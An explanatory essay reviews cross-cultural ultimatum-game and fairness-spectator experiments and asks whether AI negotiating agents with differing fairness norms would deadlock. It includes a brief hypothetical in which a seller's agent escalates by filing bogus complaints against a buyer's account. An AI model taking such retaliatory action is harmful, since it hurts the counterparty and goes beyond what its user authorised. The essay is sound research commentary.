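# What cross-cultural fairness experiments imply for AI agents with conflicting bargaining norms

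## The ultimatum game and the question about AI agents

The ultimatum game is an economic experiment in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Researchers have run thousands of versions since the early 1980s because the game shows how much money people will give up to reject an offer they consider unfair. Most of the early players were university students. In *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report games from fifteen small-scale societies, where behaviour varied far more between groups than it had among students.

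A similar question about fairness now arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with some tools, that carries out tasks such as haggling for a user without asking for approval at every step. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that AI companies are considering agents that negotiate prices, customer-service disputes and pay. According to the report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The company has also asked law firms for advice. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

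*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which two companies separately train systems to negotiate for them and release them without coordinating. The systems turn out to follow incompatible norms, much as governments disagree about fair shares in climate talks. Together with the human experiments, this scenario suggests that agents from different developers will fail to agree, or will harm each other, because their standards of fairness conflict. That prediction combines three claims: that the agents' norms differ, that the difference causes bargains to fail, and that the agents then harm each other. Norms may differ without causing any bargain to fail, and agents that fail to agree may simply walk away.

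### Splitting 100 units

Suppose an experimenter gives the proposer 100 units to divide, and both players care only about money. The responder gets nothing by rejecting, so even an offer of 1 is worth accepting. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 99. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, which means solving the last move first and then working back.

Students instead most often offer 50%, according to Henrich and colleagues, with a mean offer between 40 and 45%, and responders refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Güth and Kocher (2013) report similar results in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, but with more rejection of low offers. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, and acceptance falls quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20%.

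With responders like these, a large offer also earns the proposer more on average. A proposer who offers 20 keeps 80 about half the time, for an average of 40, while one who offers 50 almost always keeps 50. So even a proposer with no interest in fairness would offer between 40 and 50, given a realistic view of responders.

In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse the first player's division of the sum. Among students, the most common gift then falls to zero and the mean to between 20 and 30%. Some of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore probably caution about refusal, though the dictators' gifts suggest that caution is not the only motive.

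In 1977 Werner Güth, newly a professor in Cologne, got 1,000 German marks from a workshop to run experiments, and he wanted the simplest strategic model of bargaining he could find. This led to the first ultimatum experiment, published in Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze's *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* reports that, with 4 or 10 marks at stake, 7 of 21 proposers offered half and the mean offer was 37%. A week later, with experienced players, the mean offer fell to 32%, only 2 of 21 proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. Practice moved proposers slightly towards the money-maximising prediction, but their offers were still far from it.

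The prediction is less secure than its two-line derivation suggests. Suppose a responder accepts any offer of at least *y* and refuses anything less, where *y* can be any amount from zero to the whole sum. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly *y*, and the responder's best reply to that offer is to accept it. Neither can gain by changing course alone, which is what game theorists mean by an equilibrium. As Güth and Kocher point out, every possible division of the sum is therefore an equilibrium outcome. Backward induction picks out the division in which the proposer keeps nearly everything only by assuming that a responder would never carry out a threat to refuse money. If responders do carry it out, a population in which everybody offers 50 and refuses less is stable, and so is one in which everybody offers 20 and refuses less, and the rules of the game favour neither.

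The cut-off is the responder's minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share he or she will accept. Experimenters often ask for it directly, before the responder has seen any proposal. This method assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would accept every larger one. That is usually true, but a few responders also refuse the rare offers of more than half.

### A bicycle for $65

Most bargaining has more moves than the ultimatum game. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent one week buying and selling belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who then handed over the actual goods. In one sale, the seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repair. The buyer's agent, which could spend up to $100, pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and the two agreed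 on $65. Neither agent checked with the employee it represented. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices.

If the two agents had failed to reach a deal, the seller would have kept a bicycle she did not want and the buyer would have kept his money. This outcome, what each party gets without an agreement, is the disagreement point. In the ultimatum game, it is zero for both. In a market, it depends on who else is buying and selling, and a party with a good alternative can hold out for a better offer.

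The agents could also have reached more than one deal. In a parallel run of the same market, a smaller, weaker model represented the same seller, and the same bicycle went to the same buyer for $38. The agents evidently judged both prices better than no sale, but the buyer does better at $38 and the seller at $65. This is a bargaining problem, a situation in which several agreements would benefit everyone but the parties prefer different ones. Stastny and colleagues define the term more strictly, as a game with several equilibria that are Pareto-optimal (no one can do better without someone else doing worse) and over which the parties' preferences conflict.

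People often choose among such agreements by appealing to a fairness principle, a general rule for selecting a division. In the bicycle sale, "take something off for the worn tires" ties the price to the condition of the goods, while "split the difference" treats the two sides' last positions as equally deserving. A fairness norm is a principle or standard that a group shares and usually enforces. Social science definitions of norms tend to include both a rule about acceptable behaviour and a sanction for breaking it, such as refusing the offer in the ultimatum game.

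Suppose now that the seller's agent had treated the listed price as the only fair one and refused anything below $75, while the buyer's agent held that nobody should pay more than $55 for a bicycle with a faulty latch. The agents would have made no deal, even though both owners would have been happy with $65. This is deadlock, in which bargaining ends without agreement although some agreement would have benefited both sides. If the bicycle had been worth $80 to the seller and $50 to the buyer, no price could have suited both, and ending without a sale would have been the right result. A count of failed negotiations can therefore include cases that are not deadlocks.

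A party escalates when it goes beyond refusal and accepts a loss to make the other worse off, or threatens to. The seller's agent might, for instance, spend an hour filing bogus complaints against the buyer's account. Refusing an offer also hurts a proposer who expected 80 and gets nothing, but it only returns both parties to the disagreement point, while escalation pushes someone below it.

### The argument in premises

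With these terms fixed, the argument from human experiments to failures between AI agents needs five premises to reach deadlock.

1. Fairness norms differ between societies. This would be false if people everywhere made and refused much the same offers once experimenters held the rules and the stakes constant.
2. People refuse at a cost to themselves when someone breaks a norm. This would be false if refusals came from confusion about the rules, or disappeared when refusing cost real money.
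3. People with different norms agree less often when they meet. This would be false if mixed pairs struck deals as often as pairs drawn from a single society.
4. AI systems acquire different norms from their data, their language or their developer. This would be false if models from different developers, prompted in different languages, proposed and accepted the same divisions.
5. AI systems hold to these norms at a cost and do not adapt. This would be false if agents took a poor deal over no deal, or moved towards the other side's norm after a few exchanges.

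The conclusion is that bargaining between AI agents with different origins will often end in deadlock. Concluding that deadlock will lead to escalation requires one more premise.

6. A failed bargain gives a party both a reason and the means to do harm. This would be false if agents gained nothing by hurting a counterpart after the talks had failed, or had no way of doing it.

Claim (3) does not follow from (1) and (2). Take two invented populations that divide 100 units. In the first, proposers offer 50 and responders refuse anything below 40. In the second, proposers offer 25 and responders refuse anything below 15. Within each population, responders accept the usual offer. When a proposer from the first meets a responder from the second, the responder would take as little as 15, is offered 50, and accepts. In the reverse pairing, the responder is offered 25, requires at least 40, and refuses.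 The two norms differ a great deal, and responders enforce them by giving up the offers they refuse, yet one of the two mixed pairings still reaches agreement.

Even the failing pair could reach a deal. A proposer from the second population who knew the responder's minimum would offer 40 and keep 60 rather than end up with nothing. The outcome therefore depends on what the proposer knows and on whether anyone gets a second try. The ultimatum game allows only one offer, while the bicycle agents exchanged three prices before they settled.

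Some conflicts are harder to resolve. If each side insists on at least 60 of the 100 units, perhaps because each thinks it contributed more, no division satisfies both, however well they understand each other. Two parties can agree only if their minimums add up to no more than the total. The argument for deadlock is most plausible when the parties' ideas of fairness make their minimums exceed that limit, and weaker when they have only guessed wrong about each other.

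The step from people to AI agents depends on premises (4) and (5). Premise (1) gives some support to (4), because a model trained on one society's writing could pick up that society's norms. But (4) could be true even if human societies did not differ, because developers also shape their models deliberately. Premise (5) has two parts, and deadlock requires both. An agent that has firm views about fairness but can also act on its counterpart's principle has a way to avoid deadlock that a rigid agent lacks. Stastny and colleagues would call such an agent norm-adaptive.

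The two cases also differ in who bears the cost of refusing. A human responder who refuses 20 units loses those units, but an agent that refuses a low price loses its user's money, and the user may not share the norm behind the refusal. We cannot simply assume that whatever drives people to refuse also operates in a program that does not keep the proceeds.

The standard ultimatum game provides almost no evidence about (6), because the players are anonymous and don't interact after a refusal. To find out whether a failed bargain leads to harm, an experimenter has to let the players do something to each other afterwards.

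## How offers and refusals vary between societies

In the early 1990s it looked as if people everywhere played the ultimatum game in much the same way. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana and Tokyo made similar offers, and students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, later did too. The first clear exception came in 1996 from the Machiguenga, who hunt, fish and grow manioc in the Peruvian Amazon. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, Henrich reports that 21 Machiguenga proposers offered an average of 26% of the money, most often 15%, and that responders refused only one offer.

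Each pair divided 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hire in the area. To check whether his procedure had caused the low offers, Henrich ran nearly the same game with 15 pairs of graduate students at UCLA. He set the stake at $160, again about 2.3 days' pay, and chose the students from a single department because it had about 70 members, roughly the number of adults in the village. The students offered 48% on average.

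Some differences remain despite the control. Many Machiguenga players needed numerous examples before they understood the rules, and Henrich excluded several who still could not answer the test questions after half an hour. Most of those who played on the second day had already heard about the game. Even so, confusion does not explain the low offers well. When Henrich asked the few Machiguenga who offered half whether their neighbours would have accepted less, they said yes, for sure, so they knew they were offering more than they had to. These proposers had more contact with Westerners, especially missionaries, than the other players did, and Henrich suggests that they may have picked up a foreign idea of fairness.

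### Fifteen societies

Because the result from a single village in Peru could have been a fluke, twelve experienced fieldworkers met several behavioural economists in Los Angeles in 1997 to redesign the experiments for remote places and for players who could not read. They then took the ultimatum game to fifteen societies in twelve countries. Three of the societies lived by foraging, six by slash-and-burn gardening, four by nomadic herding and two by small-scale farming. In all, 564 pairs played one game each, and neither player knew who the other was. The stake was worth at least one day's local wage, and ten days' wages in Lamalera, Indonesia.

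Henrich and colleagues report that mean offers in the small-scale societies ranged from about 26% to 58%, although their own table gives 25% and 57%. These extremes are both lower and higher than the mean offers found among students. The table in this section lists eight of the fifteen societies in order of mean offer, and counts an offer of 20% or less as low.

| Society | Country | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers refused | Low offers refused |
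|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua | Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
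| Lamalera | Indonesia | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 (sham offers) | 3 of 8 (sham offers) |

Responses to low offers varied between societies. Offers of 30% or less made up more than half of those to Quichua responders and 47% of those to Tsimane responders, who accepted all of these low offers. Hadza proposers were about as stingy, but Hadza responders refused 24% of all offers and 9 of the 21 low ones. In New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half, whereas students hardly ever refuse offers above half.

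Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount, which is the money-maximising prediction, in any of the fifteen societies. The prediction did better for responders, who accepted nearly every offer in about half of the societies. For some groups, though, this is weak evidence that they would accept low offers. Aché proposers seldom offered less than 40%, so Aché responders had few low offers to refuse. Even the Tsimane received only five offers of 20% or less. They accepted all five, but there would be about a one in twenty chance of this even if they were inclined to refuse 45% of such offers.

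The Lamalera figures require caution for a different reason. Proposers there were so generous that the experimenter made up low offers to see how responders would react, and the refusals in the table are responses to those made-up offers.

### Gifts, whales and meat

Some Au and Gnau players refused offers of more than half. In their villages, as in much of Melanesia, people seek status by giving gifts. Accepting a gift, even an unrequested one, creates a strong obligation to repay it. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as support in a political alliance, and a person with unpaid debts ranks below the creditor. Villagers therefore often refuse gifts that are too large. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players brought this habit into the game, even though it was anonymous and no debt could follow.

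People in Lamalera live by hunting whales in large crews. When a crew lands a big catch, a designated person cuts it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including some who took no part in the hunt. In the game, proposers divided ten days' wages, which may have felt like dividing a whale. Sixty-three percent offered an equal split, and most of the others offered more than half.

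The Aché and the Hadza both have a long history of foraging, but they differ in how willingly they share food. A successful Aché hunter often leaves the animal outside camp for others to find, to avoid boasting, and takes no share of it himself. A Hadza hunter sometimes waits at the edge of camp until dark and then smuggles the meat into his shelter. The Hadza share a great deal, but they complain about it and share partly because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the ultimatum game, 79% of Aché proposers offered 40% or half of the money, while many Hadza proposers tried to keep most of it and several got nothing because the responder refused.

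The researchers drew most of these parallels after seeing the results, and a fieldworker who knows a society well can probably find a custom to match almost any pattern of play. The Aché case has a further weakness, because the experimenters explained the rules by comparing the game to the way the Aché divide the fat of a hunted animal. If Aché players then behaved as they do when sharing meat, the instructions may have prompted them.

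The Orma, who are herders in Kenya, provide better evidence because they connected the game to everyday life themselves. They played a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally. They immediately recognised it as a *harambee*, a collection that households hold to pay for a school or a road, and called it "the harambee game". On average, they put 58% of their money into the pot.

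### What predicts a society's offers

The researchers also looked for features of a society that would predict its offers. They ranked each society on its payoffs to cooperation, meaning how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. The whale hunters of Lamalera ranked highest, at 7, while the Machiguenga and the Tsimane, whose families produce nearly everything they need, ranked lowest, at 1. A second index, aggregate market integration, averages a society's ranks for how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making takes place above the household.

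Both indices predicted mean offers, and together they accounted for 47% of the variation between societies. In percentage points, the fitted equation is

mean offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (market integration).

For Lamalera, with ranks of 7 and 9 on the two indices, the equation predicts a mean offer of 52%, and the actual mean was 57%. For the Machiguenga, with ranks of 1 and 4.5, it predicts 34%, and the actual mean was 26%. The equation puts the two societies in the right order but misses their means by 5 and 8 points. That is respectable for two crude indices, but too imprecise to treat the equation as a law of behaviour.

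The indices are crude. The fieldworkers produced the rankings by standing in a line, comparing the society each had studied with their neighbours' societies, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. They did this after returning from the field but before analysing the data. Henrich and colleagues checked that swapping any two adjacent ranks made little difference to the results, but that check would not catch a larger error, and there may be one. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) gives the Achuar of Ecuador a rank of 1 for payoffs to cooperation, while the later paper gives them 5. The equation predicts a mean Achuar offer of 31% with the lower rank and 40% with the higher one, and the actual mean was 43%. The lower rank may be a misprint, but with only 17 data points a change of this size matters.

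Across the whole sample, a proposer's age, sex, schooling and wealth relative to neighbours made no reliable difference to the offer, and a responder's age, sex and wealth did not affect the chance of a refusal. There were some exceptions. Tsimane men, for example, offered somewhat more than Tsimane women. But the researchers tested so many combinations that a few such differences would have turned up by chance.

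The market effect was also absent within most societies. If trading with strangers teaches people to share equally with them, the people who trade most within a society should offer most. But wage labour was unrelated to offers in six of the societies, and wage earners clearly offered more only among the Orma. Across five Tsimane villages at different distances from the only market town, distance did not predict offers either, although a proposer's village did. People may learn from their neighbours how to treat strangers, whether or not they trade much themselves. Alternatively, market integration may merely accompany some other difference between societies that explains their offers. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the direction of causation.

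The society people belonged to explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was between people of the same society. The Hadza's mean offer of 33%, for instance, combines 40% in the largest camp with 27% in the smaller ones, even though families constantly move between camps.

### Did the experimenters create the differences?

Twelve fieldworkers in remote places ran their experiments differently. Some told players the money belonged to the pair, while others said it belonged to the first player. Some explained the rules to a crowd, and others went from house to house. In Lamalera, players divided packets of cigarettes because using cash might have looked like gambling. In Ecuador, the researcher called people together for a *minga*, the local word for a cooperative work gathering, which could have put them in a generous mood.

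Among students, changes in procedure have small effects. Presenting the game as a seller naming a price shifts the mean offer by about 10 percentage points, and multiplying the stakes by as much as 25 shifts it by only one or two. The gap between the Machiguenga and the UCLA students was 22 points, with the same experimenter and almost the same script. In Chile, the same experimenter recorded a mean offer of 34% among Mapuche farmers. Differences in procedure therefore probably don't explain the whole spread.

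An even closer comparison comes from Conambo in Ecuador, where Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. One researcher ran the game with both groups and paired players at random, so both groups' proposers faced the same mix of responders. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. Neither the instructions nor the actual risk of refusal can explain this gap, though its size is uncertain because each group had only about 15 proposers.

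Some of the similarities between societies are also open to doubt. Torguud Mongols and Kazakhs played similarly despite deep cultural and historical differences, and so did the Au and the Gnau, who cannot understand each other's languages. In each pair, the same researcher ran the experiments with both groups. Neighbouring peoples may well share a norm, but a researcher's personal style could also make two groups look alike. Henrich and colleagues found no link between how long a researcher had spent in the field and the offers people made, but could not rule out experimenter effects entirely.

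Henrich, McElreath and colleagues remedied this in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) by repeating the work under common rules with 1,762 adults in fifteen populations, some of them new to the project. The stake was always one day's local wage. Translators put the script into the local language and back again to catch errors, and each player had to answer at least two test questions correctly in a row. The researchers also stopped people who were waiting to play from discussing the game.

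The most useful change was that each responder had to accept or refuse every possible offer, in steps of 10%, before hearing the actual one. The researchers could therefore see how Tsimane or Samburu responders would treat a very low offer even if no proposer made one. In every population, refusals became more common as offers fell from half towards zero, but the rates differed widely. Fewer than 15% of responders would refuse an offer of 10% in five of the populations, including the Tsimane and the Samburu, while in four others more than 60% would. The low Tsimane rate shows that the acceptance of their five low offers in the first round was not just chance.

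The New Guinea pattern also turned out to be less unusual than it had seemed. In 6 of the 14 populations of non-students, responders became more likely to refuse as offers rose from half towards the whole sum, and in two populations about half or more refused an offer of the whole sum. Other researchers had already recorded such refusals in Russia and China.

Populations differed just as much in a game with an onlooker. A third player watched someone divide a sum with another player and could give up a fifth of their own money to fine the divider three times that amount. When the divider gave the other player nothing, about 28% of Tsimane and Hadza onlookers paid for the fine, compared with more than 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Societies thus differ in how many bystanders will pay to enforce sharing norms, as well as in what those norms require.

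The 2006 experiments used the same rules and stakes everywhere, so they come close to a fair test of the argument's first premise, and the societies still differed. The results for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane also largely matched those from the first round, despite the new procedure.

### Is "culture" a name for what is left over?

Researchers can show that populations differ more easily than they can explain why. In the 2006 data, a responder's population accounted for 34% of the variation in minimum acceptable offers. Adding age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth raised the figure to 41.5%. Those personal measures alone accounted for 16%. About 26 percentage points of the variation therefore depend on where a person lives and not on any personal measure in the study.

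Those 26 points may not all reflect culture, because a population label covers everything that people at one site share, including the experimenter, how the translated words sounded and how far players trusted the promise of anonymity. A norm probably explains much of the difference, since the difference persists between rounds, but the statistics alone do not show that it does.

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) replaced the fieldworkers' ranking of societies by market integration with a direct measure, the share of a household's calories that it buys rather than grows, hunts or fishes. The Hadza bought none of their food, while the people of Accra, the capital of Ghana, bought all of it. Mean offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 51%. This spread was not much smaller than in the first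 round, so loose procedures had not caused most of the earlier variation.

Communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food made ultimatum offers about 2 points higher. Followers of Islam or Christianity offered about 10 points more than followers of a local religion or none. The predicted offer is therefore about 20 points higher in a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion than in one that buys none and follows a local religion, a difference that covers most of the range between populations. In the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, market integration alone accounted for 52% of the variation between population means, so fear of refusal cannot be the only reason market societies offer more.

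Refusals instead increased with community size. In the researchers' model, the most common minimum acceptable offer rises from zero in a community of 50 people to half in a community of 5,000. They reason that gossip and reputation can deter cheating in a small camp, where everyone knows who cheated whom, while a town needs many people who will punish strangers at their own expense.

The results for markets and community size held up when the researchers added controls for continent and tried several alternative specifications. The effect of religion disappeared once they controlled for continent, because the few people who did not follow a world religion came from a handful of populations. Two New Guinea populations, the Au and the Sursurunga, fitted the market pattern poorly. The Au bought only 1% of their calories but still made fairly high offers. Markets and community size are specific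 parts of "culture" that help explain how people play these games, but the whole model for ultimatum offers accounted for only 14% of the variation between individuals.

Incompatible minimums block a deal whether they come from markets, religion or the customs of gift exchange, so the cause of a norm matters less to the argument about bargaining than it does to anthropology. The cause matters more for predicting which norm a person will bring to a new kind of bargain. For example, if Au players refuse large offers because gifts create debts, they may behave quite differently when selling a bicycle.

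### Averages across countries

Most comparisons between countries sample one city and treat it as representative of the whole nation, a weakness that the work in small-scale societies exposed. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003), Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen point out that a gap between Pittsburgh and Jerusalem reveals little about the United States and Israel unless one knows the gap between Pittsburgh and New York. Results for the same two countries can also conflict. The four-city study by Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but a later study by other researchers found the reverse.

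"Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments: Evidence from a Meta-Analysis" combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. The paper grouped the countries into regions and controlled for the stakes, the players' experience and the way experimenters asked for decisions. Offers did not differ significantly between regions, but refusal rates did. Asian responders refused 13 percentage points more often than responders in the eastern United States, and responders in the western United States refused 7 percentage points less often than those in the east.

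The regions are so broad that they hide differences between proposers like those in the fifteen-society study, so the two results need not conflict. The South American group combines mean offers of 26% in Peru and 51% in Paraguay, which average out to an ordinary figure. The Asian group combines Japan and Indonesia with Mongolia, where responders refused 5% of offers, and Papua New Guinea, where they refused 34%. The Asian difference also passed only the weaker of the two significance tests. The difference that passed the stricter test was within a single country, between the two halves of the United States, which supports the authors' concern about treating one city's results as a whole nation's.

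The method of asking affected refusal rates about as much as the region did. Refusal rates were about 13 points higher in experiments where responders had to state in advance which offers they would accept than in those where they answered a specific offer. Anyone comparing refusal rates between two countries, or two AI models, first has to check that the experimenters asked in the same way.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures of national culture could predict how people played. Individualism, acceptance of unequal power, general trust and approval of competition had no detectable effect, and neither did national income or inequality. Only respect for authority predicted offers, which were lower in countries where people reported more of it. With that many measures, one such result could easily be luck. The small-scale studies had a clear advantage because they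 looked at things people do every day, such as buying food and living in a town, while national scores for individualism come from a questionnaire that IBM gave its employees.

### The range behind most online text

Language models learn mainly from written text, and many of the people who made the most unusual offers could not read or write. Most online text presumably comes from large, literate market societies. The United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan are a rough sample of these societies, and students represent their populations tolerably well, since experiments outside American universities have found much the same behaviour as experiments inside them.

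In the figures Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, mean offers in these five countries range from 34% in Britain to 45% in Japan, a range of about 10 points, compared with 32 across the fifteen small-scale societies. Refusal rates vary more, from 9% in the western United States and 10% in Germany to 31% in France. That range is about 20 points, compared with 40 in the small-scale societies, where the Tsimane refused no offers and the Gnau refused 40%.

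Several of these averages could change considerably with more data. The German figure comes from a single result, the British one from two, and the French and Japanese ones from three each, with different stakes and procedures. Spain's mean offer of 27% is about the same as that of the Machiguenga of the Amazon, but it also comes from a single result, which is too little evidence to conclude that the two populations share similarly. The 25 countries do not include China or India, whose people write a great deal of online text.

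Still, the norms in two models' training texts probably differ less than those of the Machiguenga and Lamalera. A better first guess is a difference of ten percentage points between typical offers. A gap that small need not prevent a deal, because responders in all five countries will usually accept an offer of 40%. The larger differences in refusals are harder to dismiss, because a deal fails if the responder refuses.

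## Disagreement over which division is fair

Players in the ultimatum game divide money that neither has earned. Half each is the natural standard, and much of the variation between societies can be read as differences in how far below half an offer may fall. Partners who share work or property often have a more basic disagreement about which division is fair.

Suppose two weavers, Ana and Ben, sell ten baskets together for 100 units. Ana wove six and Ben wove four. If both believe in equal shares, they may still differ in how much unfairness they will tolerate. Ana might accept as little as 40 and Ben as little as 45. Those minimums add up to 85, so any division that gives Ana between 40 and 55 suits both. Now suppose Ben still believes in equal shares, but Ana thinks each should be paid for the baskets they wove. Ana considers 60 fair and would accept as little as 56, while Ben considers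 50 fair and would accept as little as 46. Both would accept less than they consider fair, but their minimums add up to 102, so no division suits both.

A little algebra shows why the two cases differ. Call the shares that the parties consider fair *f₁* and *f₂*, and call the amounts they will go below those shares *t₁* and *t₂*. A deal is possible when

*t₁* + *t₂* ≥ *f₁* + *f₂* − total.

When both parties apply the same principle to the same facts, their fair shares add up to exactly the total. The right-hand side is then zero, so some deal exists even if neither will accept less than their fair share. When they apply different principles, their fair shares can add up to more than the total, and a deal requires them to give up the excess between them. Ana and Ben's fair shares exceeded the total by 10 units, but each was willing to give up only 4, so no deal was acceptable to both.

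The two conflicts also feel different to the people in them. If Ana and Ben both believe in equal shares and Ben offers her 38, he knows that he is asking for more than half. Ana wants 2 more, which he can easily afford, and neither has to change their mind about what is fair. But if Ana believes in payment by output and Ben offers her 50, he thinks he has been fair, while she thinks he is taking 10 units that she earned. If he then adds 3, he thinks he is being generous, but she thinks he is still keeping 7 units of her money. Each may well conclude that the other is cheating and using talk of fairness to hide it. Ben could still settle the matter by offering 56, which Ana would accept, but that is more than he thinks anyone could reasonably ask of him.

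Parties with different principles can still make compatible claims. If Ana were the one who believed in equal shares and Ben in shares based on output, she would claim 50 units and he would claim 40, leaving 10 unclaimed. Their claims conflict when each party holds the principle that favours it.

Parties who share a principle may also disagree over a division because they disagree about the facts. If Ana and Ben both believe in payment by output but each remembers weaving six of the ten baskets, each will claim 60. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) describes how people who agree that effort should be rewarded can still disagree about redistribution, because some attribute income differences to effort and talent and others to background and luck. The causes of income differences are harder to check than the number of baskets each person wove.

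### Luck and merit in sixty countries

People who stand to gain from a division don't reliably reveal what they think is fair, so researchers often ask a third party, called a spectator. The largest such experiment is *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries decided how to pay pairs of real workers.

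The polling company Gallup ran the experiment in 2018 as part of its World Poll. According to the draft results in *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), at least 1,000 people took part in each country, with more than 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. The workers all came from the same online marketplace. In each pair, one worker stood to receive $6, converted to local purchasing power, and the other nothing. The spectator could keep this division, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

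Each spectator was randomly assigned to one of three groups, which heard different explanations. The first group learned that a lottery had picked the worker with the $6. The second learned that this worker had been more productive than the other. The third learned that a lottery had picked the worker, but also that half of any money the spectator moved would be lost, so equal pay meant $2 each instead of $3.

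The researchers measured the inequality each spectator left by dividing the difference between the two workers' pay by their total pay. This gives 1 if the spectator changes nothing, 0.5 for the partial transfer and 0 for equal pay. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports averages of 0.366 when the gap came from luck and 0.678 when it came from merit, an increase of 85%. The wasteful transfer had a much smaller effect, which Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, puts at 14%, even though equalising the pay destroyed a third of the money. Most people evidently cared more about where the inequality came from than about how much money would be left.

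The study sorts people into three groups. Egalitarians consider inequality unfair whether it reflects performance or luck. Meritocrats accept inequality that reflects performance but not luck. Libertarians accept both kinds, provided nobody broke the rules. These labels describe choices about the workers' pay and don't necessarily match people's politics.

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, write the three views as formulas. Two people earn a total of *X*. The first produces *a₁* and sells it at a price *p₁* that he or she cannot control, and the second produces *a₂* and sells it at *p₂*. The first person's fair share is then

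- *X* / 2 for an egalitarian,
- *X* × *a₁* / (*a₁* + *a₂*) for a meritocrat,
- *X* × *a₁p₁* / (*a₁p₁* + *a₂p₂*) for a libertarian.

Suppose Ana sold her six baskets on a rainy day for 5 units each, while Ben sold his four to a passing tour group for 17.50 each. They still have 100 units to divide, of which Ana brought in 30 and Ben 70. An egalitarian would give Ana 50, a meritocrat 60 and a libertarian 30. If Ana argues as a meritocrat and Ben as a libertarian, their claims add up to 130 units. That is 30 more than they have, three times the excess when every basket sold for the same price.

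### Who holds which view

Rutar gives the worldwide shares as 37% meritocratic, 37% libertarian and 27% egalitarian (rounded). The meritocratic share is largest in Canada (70%), followed by Australia (68%) and Italy (65%). The libertarian share is largest in China (71%), followed by Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). For India, AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that a majority opposed redistributing gains from luck, so the libertarian share there is above half by the study's definition. Egalitarians are somewhat more common in poorer countries, but their share varies less than the other two.

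These percentages are estimates, because each spectator made only one decision and so nobody revealed a view on both luck and merit. The researchers took the share who accepted inequality from luck as the libertarians, the share who equalised pay even when one worker had done better as the egalitarians, and the rest as the meritocrats. This method works only if almost nobody equalises earned differences while leaving lucky ones alone. It also sorts people into three types when their views may lie on a continuum. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, find that most of their respondents take intermediate positions and fewer are strict egalitarians or libertarians.

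Most of the disagreement between countries is about luck. When a lottery had picked the winner, Norwegian spectators left the least inequality, with a large majority equalising the pay, and Chinese spectators left the most. Western countries differ from the rest less consistently than the top of the list suggests. In the 2020 draft ranking of dislike for lucky gains, Jordan and Egypt came fourth and fifth, while Germany came 37th and Spain 46th. The United States was in the middle on luck, but it was among the four countries that accepted the most inequality based on merit, together with China, Vietnam and Estonia. An American and a Chinese negotiator might therefore agree about a bonus for good work but disagree about a windfall.

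Norway and the United States are also useful to compare because Norway has a reputation for equality and the United States for rewarding merit. In an earlier experiment with much the same design, Almås and colleagues found a similar share of meritocrats in both countries, but more libertarians among the Americans and more egalitarians among the Norwegians.

People also disagree a good deal within each country. If we treat the shares as counts of people, two Canadians picked at random hold different views 42 to 47% of the time, depending on which views the other 30% of Canadians hold. Disagreement is more likely between a Canadian and a Chinese person, at 58 to 91%.

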